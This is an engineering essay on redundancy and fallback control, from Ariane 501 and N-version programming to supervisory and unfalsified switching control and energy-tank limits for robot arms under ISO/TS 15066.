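Both units had a software error when converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, because the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The programmers had found seven variables that might cause such an error, but protected only four of them to limit the computer's workload. They left the velocity-related variable unprotected because they judged that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. Its value did stay within the limit on the older Ariane 4, which used practically the same unit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

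The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had been stopped late. They had used this feature once, in 1989.

The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which seldom hit both units at once. But a design error is present in every copy. The hardware in both of Ariane's units was working, and a third or fourth copy would have shut down too.

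The unprotected conversion relied on an assumption about the rocket's motion that proved false in flight for both units at once. Hitomi's safe hold was much more independent of the fault that triggered it, since it used other hardware and stopped using the stuck estimate, but it failed because of its own error.

### Programs written by different people

One possible remedy for identical software failing together is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail on 1% of inputs would then fail together on only 0.01%.

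*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Each version had to pass an acceptance test with 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, and a statistical test rejected independence. The experiment shows that separate authors are not enough to make failures independent, but it does not measure how dependent failures are in other software, because the programmers were all students working on one problem.

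Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a mathematical reason. They imagine all the programmers who might write the program and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. If engineers draw two versions at random from this population, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

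> P(one given version fails) = E[θ]
>
> P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. Independence would require P(both fail) to equal (E[θ])², so the variance would have to be zero. In other words, two versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur. The programmers need not talk to each other or make the same mistake for their programs to fail together, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

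Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard and defeat each version with probability 0.5, while the remaining 98% cause no failures.

| System | Failures if versions were independent | Failures with 2% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1% | 1% |
| Two versions, if either suffices | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Three versions with a majority vote | 0.03% | 1% |

Adding a second version only halves the failure rate, and voting among three is no more reliable than using one. On a hard input, each version is right half the time, so the majority is also right half the time. If more than half of all versions failed on hard inputs, voting would make the system less reliable than a single program.

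In this example, a primary controller would fail only on hard inputs. A fallback written by another team would succeed on 99% of all inputs in testing but on only 50% of those where the primary fails. A good overall test record is therefore weak evidence of how well a fallback will perform after the primary has failed.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that diverse versions can be expected to improve on a single one, but that it is hard to find out by how much. For an airliner's flight controls, regulations imply a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours, and a single test computer would take 114,000 years to run that long. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at such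 rates.

Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and according to Shape of Code, people have started experimenting with producing many programs from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's result holds whether or not the programmers are human. If a single language model writes all the versions, they are all drawn from the programs that model might write, and any input it tends to handle badly is hard for all of them.

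### Reducing shared and hidden faults

Eckhardt and Lee's formula covers versions from one population. Two versions from different populations, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, fail together with probability E[θ₁θ₂]. This can be zero if the inputs that are hard for one are always easy for the other. A backup therefore helps most when it has trouble with different situations from the main system, and one way to achieve this is to use different sensors.

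Nuclear plants often have protection systems with several diverse channels, each of which reads plant data separately and can shut the reactor down alone (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*). After Hitomi, JAXA recommended that when star-tracker data are unavailable, satellites should detect attitude faults from sun-sensor readings or from the power that the solar panels generate. Panel power depends on the sun's actual position relative to the panels, not on the satellite's attitude estimate.

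An independent sensor has its own limits. Neither the sun sensor nor the panels can detect the sun while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, as Hitomi was during the 7:31 contact, and panel power can also fall because of an electrical fault. If a faulty sun sensor triggered safe hold, the satellite would rely on a redundant sensor of the same type to find the sun, which protects against a broken part but not against a design error in both sensors. Sensors that work on different principles may still share an error, because Popov and colleagues point out that alternatives without software have practically disappeared for many functions, and two instruments that measure different quantities may contain the same code.

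To catch latent faults, Hitomi's other problem, engineers should test the fallback after every configuration change. JAXA now recommends uploading only parameters that engineers verified before launch or, where this is impossible, have since tested in a simulator. An even simpler check would have caught this error. No entry in the drive matrix can sensibly be negative, so a program could have rejected the table before the upload. The satellite's software could also have rejected negative firing times, but its fuel-saving step turned them into plausible ones. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly recommended verifying the range of values that each software variable can take.

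Such tests cover only what the simulator contains. Before Ariane 5's first flight, engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they used software models in place of the two inertial units, so the faulty code never ran. They considered the units already qualified, although the earlier tests had not included the Ariane 5 trajectory. A test in orbit would use the real thrusters, but it would also burn fuel, and with Hitomi's table it could have started the spin. Engineers also have to know which changes affect the fallback. Hitomi's operators changed a thruster setting because a telescope part had been extended. Engineers can easily miss such a link without a record of what each safety claim depends on.

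### When planner and safeguard share a learned model

Robots that learn can have the same weakness as Hitomi's fault check. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can use one model both to interpret its surroundings and to choose its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of common-mode failure when one network both predicts what will happen and selects or scores actions, because these functions then share data and internal representations. In its example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of sight and predicts a clear path, which the planner selects. A safeguard that checks the path with the same model would approve it.

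Planning can make this worse than it would be by chance. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to find actions that the model rates too highly. *Towards Safe World Models* also mentions this problem. Suppose the model wrongly rates 1% of actions as both safe and excellent, and the planner compares 100 actions chosen at random. There is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the planner will probably choose it. A safeguard that wrongly approves only 1% of all actions may therefore approve most of the dangerous actions that the planner proposes.

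A controller and its safeguard can share errors even when the planner doesn't use the learned model. Some robots learn their behaviour from experience simulated by a world model, then operate without the model. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that the learned behaviour can still contain the model's biases. A safeguard that uses the same world model can then make the same mistakes as the controller. Likewise, testing a controller in a world model provides evidence about the controller only if the model is sufficiently independent of it and the simulations cover the conditions of use.

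A robot's sensing can be made partly independent by adding a sensor that works on a different principle. Gao and colleagues describe how a camera image may not show whether a gripper is touching a cup, whereas a touch sensor measures the contact. But if the same network processes both the image and the touch signal, a fault in that network can affect both. A simple separate circuit that stops the arm when it measures no contact would avoid this problem, although it could not detect whether the robot has picked up the right cup.

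Training a second network for the safeguard helps less if both networks learn from the same recordings. Situations that are rare in those recordings will probably be hard for both, much as some inputs were hard for many of Knight and Leveson's students. Engineers can run a similar experiment by giving the planner and the safeguard the same situations and counting how often the safeguard approves an action that the planner should not have proposed. The test should include the planner's own choices, because the planner tends to select overrated actions, and a random sample would contain few of them.

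## Supervisors that switch among candidate models

In supervisory control, which A. Stephen Morse introduced in the 1990s and developed with João Hespanha and Daniel Liberzon, the designer avoids depending on one model by preparing a family of candidate models and a controller for each. A program called the supervisor compares the candidates' predictions with the plant's measured behaviour. If the model in use predicts badly, the supervisor switches to the controller of a candidate that has predicted better. The other candidates therefore serve as the fallback, on the assumption that at least one candidate in the family is close to the truth.

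### The parts of a supervisor

The supervisor runs an estimator for every candidate in parallel, as Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse explain in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*. Each estimator receives the plant's commands and measurements and predicts the plant's output as if that candidate were true. The supervisor scores each candidate by summing its squared prediction errors over time. A low score means the candidate's predictions have matched the data well so far.

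The supervisor cannot simply use the lowest score at every moment. When two scores are close, it would switch back and forth, and rapid switching can destabilise a plant even if each controller would stabilise it alone. One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller stays in charge. Another is hysteresis, which requires a clear lead before the supervisor switches:

> Switch when (1 + h) × (lowest score) ≤ (score of the candidate in use)

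Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prefer hysteresis to a dwell time because a bad controller can do unacceptable damage before its dwell time is over. They also show that a supervisor with m candidates and hysteresis constant h switches at most 1 + m + m·log(R)/log(1 + h) times, where R is the ratio of any one candidate's final score to the lowest initial score. If there are two candidates and noise has raised the better one's score eightfold, the supervisor switches at most 9 times with h = 1 and at most 46 times with h = 0.1.

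When an unknown quantity, such as a load's mass, can take any value in a range, the designer divides the range into pieces, each small enough for a single controller to handle. The supervisor then compares the lowest score in each piece.

### A plant that may respond in reverse

Suppose the unstable plant from the Simplex example, ẋ = x + bu, has no limits on the command u, and b is either +1 or −1 because someone may have connected the motor backwards. The controller for b = +1 is u = −2x, and the one for b = −1 is u = 2x. The right controller gives ẋ = −x, so the deviation decays, but the wrong one gives ẋ = 3x, which makes the deviation grow twentyfold every second.

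Let the true value be −1, and let the supervisor start with the controller for +1 at x = 1. The estimator for candidate p computes a prediction x̂ from

> dx̂/dt = x + pu − (x̂ − x)

where the last term pulls the prediction towards the measured state. Without noise, the right candidate's error stays at zero, while the wrong candidate's error grows as e³ᵗ − e⁻ᵗ. Both scores start at 0.25, a small constant that stops the supervisor from reacting to tiny errors. With h = 1, the supervisor switches when the wrong candidate's score reaches 0.5. This happens after 0.30 seconds, when x is about 2.5. The right controller then needs another 0.9 seconds to bring x back to 1.

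The size of the excursion depends on the starting state and the switching rule:

| Starting state | Switching rule | Time of switch | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | h = 1 | 0.86 s | 1.3 |
| 1 | h = 1 | 0.30 s | 2.5 |
| 10 | h = 1 | 0.07 s | 12.5 |
| 1 | h = 0.2 | 0.19 s | 1.8 |
| 1 | Dwell time of 1 s | 1 s | 20 |

In every row the supervisor finds the right controller and x decays to zero. But if the machine breaks when |x| exceeds 2, as in the Simplex example, three of the five runs fail. In the run with h = 1 that starts at x = 1, the machine breaks after 0.23 seconds, before the supervisor switches. Eventual stability is therefore much weaker than never violating a constraint. With h = 1, this supervisor keeps |x| below 2 only if x starts within about 0.62 of zero. That interval is its certified set, assuming b is exactly +1 or −1 and there is no noise.

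A smaller h makes the supervisor react sooner but also lets noise trigger a switch more easily. A small test input could also distinguish the candidates sooner, but it would disturb the plant.

Old evidence can slow the supervisor if the plant changes again. In the run with h = 1 that starts from x = 1, the score of the rejected candidate, +1, has reached about 18 by the time x has decayed. If someone then reconnects the motor correctly, the candidate in use becomes wrong, but its score has to rise from 0.25 to about 36 before the supervisor switches, and by then x has grown to almost 15. Hespanha and colleagues' 2003 design reduces this problem by giving older errors exponentially less weight.

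### What the stability theorem assumes

The stability proof links the prediction errors to the state. If the plant matches some candidate, that candidate's errors are small. The switching rule ensures that the errors of the candidate in use are not much larger. The designer has chosen the controllers so that the state cannot stay large while those errors are small, and switching must not destroy this property. It follows that the state is small too. The 2003 paper makes this precise for linear plants:

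All signals in the system stay bounded if the true plant matches, or is close enough to, one of the candidate models, each controller stabilises its assigned models with some margin, and the noise and disturbances are bounded.

If one model is exactly right and there is no noise, switching stops after a finite time and the output decays exponentially to zero. If there is noise, the designer does not need to know its bound.

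For any range of starting states, the theorem guarantees some positive tolerance for a plant outside the family, but a wider range may require a smaller tolerance. "Bounded" means only that some finite limit exists, so all five runs in the table satisfy the theorem, including the one that reaches 20.

A simulation with an unknown gain sign, in the tutorial by Hespanha and colleagues, illustrates what "near the family" can mean. The plant is nonlinear and has two unknown parameters. The family covers 21 values of one and both signs of the other, for 42 candidates. The true parameters changed during the run and differed from the listed values by up to 1%, and the supervised plant still followed its target. This result is encouraging for small errors but is little evidence that the method can handle damage the designer did not foresee.

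### Discarding controllers without a plant model

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, note that choosing a controller by its model may destabilise the plant, because even the best model in the family can differ from the plant. Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, instead test the controllers directly, using recorded commands and measurements to discard those that are inconsistent with the performance goal, possibly before they have run the plant.

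To do this, the program asks what target would have made a given controller issue exactly the recorded commands. Suppose a controller with gain K computes u = K(r − y), where r is the target and y the measured output. If the record contains u and y, the controller would have produced it if the target had been

> r̃ = u/K + y

This is the controller's fictitious reference, r̃. The program then computes a cost, which is high if the command u or the tracking error r̃ − y is large compared with r̃. The program keeps the largest value this ratio has reached so far, so a controller's cost can never fall. It switches to another controller when that controller's cost is lower than the current one's by more than a small margin.

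In 2005 Safonov, Stefanovic and colleagues stated a condition on the cost function called cost detectability. It requires the cost of the controller on which the supervisor finally settles to stay bounded exactly when the data give no evidence that this controller makes the system unstable. A destabilizing controller therefore cannot stay in use forever with a low cost.

Wang and Safonov prove in *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers* that the method guarantees stability whenever a finite set of candidates contains a stabilising controller. Early versions also required each controller to have a stable inverse, because the program inverts the controller to find r̃. Dehghani and colleagues remove this restriction by splitting each controller into two stable parts.

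Unfalsified control needs no model of the plant, but it does assume that one of its controllers stabilises the plant. Dehghani and colleagues remark that this assumption makes sense only if the designer knows something about the plant.

### A destabilising controller can replace a good one

Dehghani and colleagues' counterexample uses the same plant as above with b = +1, and two controllers with gains 2 and 0.5. The first stabilises the plant, while the second lets deviations grow by a factor of e every two seconds. The target is a sine wave. The stabilising controller is active at the start, and the program may switch controllers every five seconds.

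After five seconds the program switches from the stabilising controller to the destabilising one because it calculates a lower cost for the second. Once the initial transients have died away, the recorded command has an amplitude of 2, the actual target has an amplitude of 1, and the stabilising controller's cost is about 5. The destabilising controller would have needed a target with an amplitude of 3.2 to produce the same record. Its errors are small relative to that target, so its cost is only about 2. The record contains no sign of the instability because the destabilising controller has not yet run the plant.

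Once that controller is in charge, the command grows while the target does not, and its cost rises. After another five seconds the program switches back for good. With a dwell time of one second it makes the same mistake twice, and the bad controller is in charge for seven seconds in total. The result also depends on the initial state x(0), here with a dwell time of five seconds:

| x(0) | Time under the destabilising controller | Largest command |
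|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4 |
| 5 | 15 s | 645 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single upper limit on this time holds for all initial states. They add that their example does not contradict the stability theorem, because the program always returns to the stabilising controller. For a fixed dwell time and a bounded set of initial states, the number of switches to the destabilising controller is also bounded.

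In the method's defense, Dehghani and colleagues concede that any other method with equally little knowledge might do no better. If the controller is a black box and the plant is unknown, running the controller is the only conclusive test. But designers usually know more. In the counterexample, even a rough model of the plant would have shown that a gain of 0.5 is too weak. The objection is serious for a fallback because a machine whose first model has just failed may be close to its limits and unable to survive a trial of a bad controller.

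### Bounds on mistakes and cost

Later work puts numbers on the learning period. Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, count a mistake whenever the system fails its objective at a time step, for example by leaving a permitted range. Their program keeps the set of all parameter values that are consistent with the data. At each step it selects a value from this set, changing its choice as little as possible, and applies a controller designed for that value. If the consistent sets are convex, meaning that they contain every point between any two of their points, the total number of mistakes is at most

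> M(2γD/ρ + 1)

where D is the width of the original parameter set, and ρ is the parameter error that the controllers tolerate. M is the largest number of mistakes the controllers make when the parameter is known to within ρ, and γ measures how economically the program changes its choice. With M = 3, γ = 2, D = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 51 mistakes. For consistent sets of other shapes, the available bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

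The program makes mistakes only while it is still learning, because the bound on mistakes in any period depends on how much the data narrow the consistent set in that period. A finite total is also a stronger result than an average that tends to zero. A system that makes √T mistakes in T steps has an average that tends to zero, but it makes a thousand mistakes in the first million steps and keeps making more.

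Ho and colleagues also bound the size of the state. The bound contains a factor of e^(αγD), where α measures how strongly a wrong parameter can amplify the state in one step. With α = 1, γ = 2 and D = 2, the factor is 55, and halving D reduces it to 7.4. They call this a safety guarantee, but the bound may be well above what the machine can withstand, and a single mistake can be fatal. In 900 simulated trials of swinging up a pole on a cart, their controller performed only slightly worse than one that knew the true model. These results assume that the true dynamics belong to the original parameter set, though that set can be very large.

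Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, treat both the plant and the controllers as black boxes. They assume that at least one controller makes the state decay at a known rate. Their algorithm picks a controller at random, favouring those with low past costs, and runs it for a number of steps. It permanently discards the controller if, k steps after it took over in state x₀, the new state violates

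> ‖x‖ ≤ κρᵏ‖x₀‖ + βw

where w bounds the disturbance and κ, ρ and β are the constants of the good controller. With κ = 2, ρ = 0.9 and no disturbance, for example, the state must have fallen to 70% of its starting size after ten steps.

Each bad controller can enlarge the state before the test removes that controller, so the bound on the state grows exponentially with the number of bad controllers. If each one can multiply the state by 3.3, five in a row can multiply it by about 390 and ten by about 150,000. Li and colleagues explain that this dependence is to be expected when the algorithm must try black-box controllers one after another. Adding candidates to make the family more likely to contain a good controller may therefore also make the worst excursion much larger.

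Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra cost compared with using the best stabilising candidate from the start. The regret grows roughly as N^(1/3)T^(2/3) for N candidates and T steps, plus a term that is exponential in the number of bad controllers but does not grow with T. They tested the algorithm on a simulated quadrotor with 81 candidate controllers. An older method did better at the beginning but worse later because it stops searching once it finds a stabilising controller. The older method may be preferable for a fallback that has to work only until the machine has landed.

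Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, reduce the regret to the order of √(T log N). For ten candidates and a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 1,500 instead of 22,000. Their algorithm works out how the latest disturbance affected the plant, then simulates how every candidate would have performed under the same disturbance, so it can evaluate a controller without trying it. A dwell time keeps the state within a limit that the designer can calculate beforehand.

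The improvement depends on much stronger assumptions. The designer must know the dynamics, or at least enough to replay the disturbances, and every candidate must stabilise the plant. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a designer who knows the dynamics can exclude destabilising controllers in advance. They also describe a method for linear systems, published by Xu in the same year, that follows a reference trajectory constructed from such simulations. Once measurements have refuted the dynamics model, the simulated costs are unreliable, and so is the evidence that every candidate stabilises the plant. Li and colleagues' algorithm performs worse but could still be used then, if one of its controllers stabilises the changed plant. Li and colleagues leave plants that change during operation to future work, so after a fault the algorithm would have to restart with all its candidates, including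 those it had discarded.

### When every candidate has been refuted

Suppose damage has reduced the actuator's effect to b = 0.3, while the supervisor's candidate models still include only b = +1 and b = −1. Both candidates predict badly, but the error for +1 is smaller, so the supervisor uses u = −2x and the plant follows ẋ = 0.4x. The deviation doubles every 1.7 seconds, and the supervisor never switches because the error for −1 is always larger. A controller outside the family, u = −5x, would have stabilised the plant.

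The least bad candidate can also be good enough to stabilise the plant. With b = 0.7, both models are still wrong, but u = −2x makes the deviation decay, as it does in this plant for every b above 0.5. With b = 0.1, the scores never differ by a factor of 2, so a supervisor with h = 1 keeps whichever controller it started with, and both controllers are destabilising.

The supervisor cannot distinguish these cases by its scores, because it only compares the scores with each other and has no threshold above which even the lowest is unacceptable. It lacks a threshold because the method does not require the designer to know how large the noise is, which is one of its advantages. Without a bound on the noise, no measurement can refute a candidate. A designer who does know a bound can test each candidate separately, using consistency sets like those of Harirchi and Ozay, and raise an alarm when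 the measurements have ruled out every candidate.

The other methods behave differently when no candidate meets their assumptions:

| Method | Assumption about the candidates | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control (Hespanha and colleagues) | The true plant is in or near the family | The supervisor keeps using the lowest score |
| Unfalsified control (Wang and Safonov) | At least one controller stabilises the plant | The program keeps using the lowest cost |
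| Consistent parameters (Ho and colleagues) | The true dynamics are in the parameter set | The consistent set can become empty, leaving no parameter to select |
| Black-box switching (Li and colleagues) | At least one controller meets a known decay rate | The algorithm may discard every controller and stop |
| Simulated costs (Nakamura and colleagues) | The dynamics are known and every controller stabilises the plant | The algorithm keeps choosing by simulated cost |

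If the data refute every candidate, they also refute the assumption that the family contains an adequate model, and none of the guarantees applies. Finding that no candidate survives is therefore more useful than knowing which one scores lowest. As long as one candidate survives, refuting the others does not undermine the assumption, and the supervisor can support a sound fallback claim if there is independent evidence for the family.

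Li and colleagues suggest relaxing the decay test and restarting when it has eliminated every controller. If some candidate stabilises the plant, a finite number of relaxations is enough to keep it. But the failure of every candidate is a reason to doubt that any of them can, and each restart gives the bad controllers another chance to enlarge the state. They therefore also suggest limiting how far the test can be relaxed and stopping the algorithm at that limit. The machine may still be running at that point, so the designer has to provide a last command or a physical safeguard whose safety does not depend on the candidates.

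## A robot arm limited by energy and force

When the data have ruled out every candidate model, a machine requires a safeguard that doesn't need a model. For a robot arm working beside people, limiting energy provides part of this protection. How hard the arm hits someone depends mostly on the energy it carries, and a controller can cap that energy without predicting exactly how the arm will move.

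### Passivity

A passive system cannot give out more energy than it has stored and received. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, state this for a system with input u and output y whose product is power. At the point where an arm touches something, u is the force on the arm and y its velocity. The system is passive if it has a storage function V(x), never negative, such that for every input and every time t

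> V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)u(s) ds

The left side is the change in stored energy, and the right side is the energy that has flowed in.

For example, the storage function of a block sliding on a table is its kinetic energy, ½mv². A push F raises this energy at the rate Fv, and friction can only lower it, so the inequality holds for any mass and any amount of friction. The block is therefore still passive if a measurement refutes its model by showing that its mass is 8 kg instead of 5 kg.

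Two passive systems in contact form a passive system. At the contact they share a velocity, and the forces on them are equal and opposite, so the power flowing into one flows out of the other. If we add the two inequalities, the contact terms cancel, and V₁ + V₂ can grow by no more than the energy supplied from outside. This argument uses no mass, stiffness or friction coefficient, so the designer of a passive arm does not need a model of the door it opens or the table it leans on. Califano and colleagues add that for any controlled robot that is not passive, some passive environment makes it unstable.

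Motors can make an arm non-passive by adding energy. Many arms use impedance control, in which the motors imitate a spring and damper between the arm and its target. If the program raises the stiffness from 100 to 500 N/m while the spring is compressed by 0.1 m, the spring's stored energy jumps from 0.5 J to 2.5 J, and the motors supply the difference. According to *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026), motors can also add energy when something blocks an arm that is following a path. The controller acts to reduce the growing error, and the energy this generates can grow without bound.

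### The energy tank

An energy tank is a number in the controller's memory that records how much energy the motors may still deliver. The controller lowers it by the work the motors do, raises it when they brake, and blocks commands that need more than is left. Califano and colleagues give the tank a state xₜ and an energy T = ½xₜ². If a program requests the force w while the arm moves at velocity v, the state changes according to

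> ẋₜ = −wv/xₜ

The tank's energy therefore changes at the rate xₜẋₜ = −wv, so the tank loses exactly the energy the motors add to the arm. The force w can come from any program, including a neural network. The equation fails when xₜ is zero, so the controller sets the force to zero if T is below a small threshold ε and the command would not refill the tank.

Suppose a 1 kg mass rests on a frictionless track, the tank holds 1 J, and ε is 0.1 J. The program commands a constant force of 1 N, as in an example by Califano and colleagues, and after two seconds it brakes with the same force until the mass stops.

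| Time | Force | Speed | Kinetic energy | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 N | 0 | 0 | 1 J |
| 1 s | 1 N | 1 m/s | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |
| 1.34 s | Blocked | 1.34 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.1 J |
| 2 s | −1 N | 1.34 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.1 J |
| 3 s | −1 N | 0.34 m/s | 0.06 J | 0.94 J |
| 3.34 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 J |

A 4 kg mass would take twice as long to drain the tank and reach only half the speed, but its kinetic energy would also stop rising at 0.9 J. The controller enforces this limit without knowing the mass. Blocking the force leaves the mass coasting until the program brakes.

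Califano and colleagues use their example to show that the proposed shortcut of defining T as e to the power xₜ does not remove the need for a threshold. With this definition, T is never zero for any finite xₜ, but the energy in the tank still runs out after 1.41 seconds, as before, and xₜ falls to minus infinity.

*An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications* (2021) describes a less crude alternative to blocking. Its program looks for the command closest to the requested one that the tank still has enough energy for.

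### Limits for contact with people

A designer needs to know how much contact a person can tolerate before deciding how much energy a tank may hold. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In the specification's "power and force limiting" mode, the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below the limits for each body region.

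According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO carried these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for installing industrial robots. The new edition also no longer classifies robots themselves as collaborative, only applications. An application includes the tool and the task, which matter because even a light, slow arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

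*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists a force limit of 140 N for a chest trapped between the robot and another object. The limit doubles to 280 N for a free impact, in which the person can recoil, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. The limits for the skull and face do not double. The pressure limits are the pressures at which contact began to hurt in a study of 100 people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. Most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when it was published (DGUV, 2019), and the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has since run three studies to refine them.

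### From force to energy and speed

ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a linear spring with stiffness k. A force F compresses the spring by F/k, and the average force on the way is F/2, so the stored energy is

> E = F²/(2k)

For a free impact on the chest, the force F is 280 N and the stiffness k is 25 N/mm, which gives an energy of 1.57 J and a compression of 11 mm. If the chest is trapped, F is 140 N and the energy is 0.39 J.

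To turn this energy into a speed limit, suppose an arm with effective mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a body part with effective mass m_H. The effective mass is how heavy each acts at the point of contact. The compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). Up to that moment the pair has lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H), and the spring has absorbed it. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives

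> v = F/√(μk)

A trapped body part cannot recoil, so it acts like an infinite mass and μ equals m_R. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation for trapping, whereas ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit. The table shows both calculations for an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, using the body masses reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

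| Body region | Free impact: energy | Free impact: speed | Trapped: energy | Trapped: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.57 J | 0.63 m/s | 0.39 J | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand | 0.52 J | 1.36 m/s | 0.13 J | 0.16 m/s |
| Face | 0.03 J | 0.14 m/s | 0.03 J | 0.08 m/s |

The arm may approach a free hand at 1.36 m/s, but only at an eighth of that speed if the hand is resting on a table. DGUV reports that trapped hands and forearms determine the design in most cases. It says the workplace layout should exclude contact with the head.

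### A tank sized for the chest

The speed limit depends on the arm's effective mass, but an energy tank can enforce the energy limit directly. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, fill the tank at the start with

> T(0) = H̄ − H(0) + ε

where H̄ is the permitted kinetic energy and H(0) the arm's kinetic energy at the start. In free motion the arm gains only what the tank loses, and the tank never falls below ε, so the arm's kinetic energy never exceeds H̄.

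Benzi and colleagues simulated a seven-jointed KUKA arm moving near a person whose chest, and later shoulders, were closest to it. The tank held 5.0 J. With ε at 3.4 J, the arm could use 1.6 J, and lowering ε to 2.5 J raised this to 2.5 J for the shoulders. The arm moved faster than the speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s that they had calculated from ISO/TS 15066. Later it slowed to below 0.37 m/s because its posture and joint motion had already brought its energy to 2.5 J.

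The comparison is biased toward the tank because the energies of 1.6 and 2.5 J come from the doubled force limits for free impacts, while the two speed limits come from the undoubled ones. With the same force limits for both, the speed limits would have been about 0.58 and 0.74 m/s. The slowdown is better evidence for the method, since an arm can carry energy in joints that a speed limit on its hand does not restrict.

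The term H(0) limits the tank's use as a fallback. If the arm starts at rest, H(0) is zero regardless of the arm's mass. But if the tank takes over a moving arm because measurements have refuted the model of its inertia, calculating H(0) requires knowing that inertia. The tank therefore has to run from the beginning, or something else has to stop the arm before the tank takes over.

Lowering the limit during a movement causes a similar problem. If the arm is carrying 2.5 J when the person turns and the chest becomes the closest body part, the arm exceeds the new limit until it has braked. It therefore has to be within the lower limit before the person turns, just as the quadrotor had to be inside the smaller certified set before its first bound failed. Benzi and colleagues only raised the limit in their simulation, and they leave for future work a proof that changing the limit is safe.

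### What remains assumed

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the estimate is often too high, which makes the arm needlessly slow, but in some postures it is too low and permits an unsafe speed. A more accurate formula requires the arm's inertia at every posture, which is part of the dynamics model. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's controller makes the arm yield to a push as a lighter arm would, which allows higher speeds under the formula. Their control law also uses the arm's inertia, so if measurements show that this inertia is wrong, the arm should return to the lower speed.

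An unregistered payload makes the speed limit too high. If the 10 kg arm picks up a 5 kg part and still moves at 0.63 m/s, it hits a chest with 327 N instead of 280 N. A tank accounts for the extra inertia, because the heavier arm reaches the energy limit at a lower speed, but it does not account for the extra weight. Benzi and colleagues' equations leave out gravity, which assumes that the motors cancel it exactly, and they can do so only if the controller has the correct payload. Gravity pulls an unregistered 5 kg part down with 49 N, so by the time the part has sunk 3.2 cm, gravity has done 1.57 J of work that the tank did not count. Errors in the force measurements also make the tank's records wrong. If the motors push 20% harder than measured, the arm can exceed the energy limit by 20%.

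The 280 N limit also assumes a blunt contact. The pressure limit for a free impact at the breastbone is 240 N/cm², so an edge that touches 0.5 cm² of the chest reaches it at 120 N if the pressure is even. This reduces the permitted energy to 0.29 J. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area would allow twice the speed, but DGUV requires the robot to meet both the pressure and the force limits, so padding helps only until the force reaches its limit.

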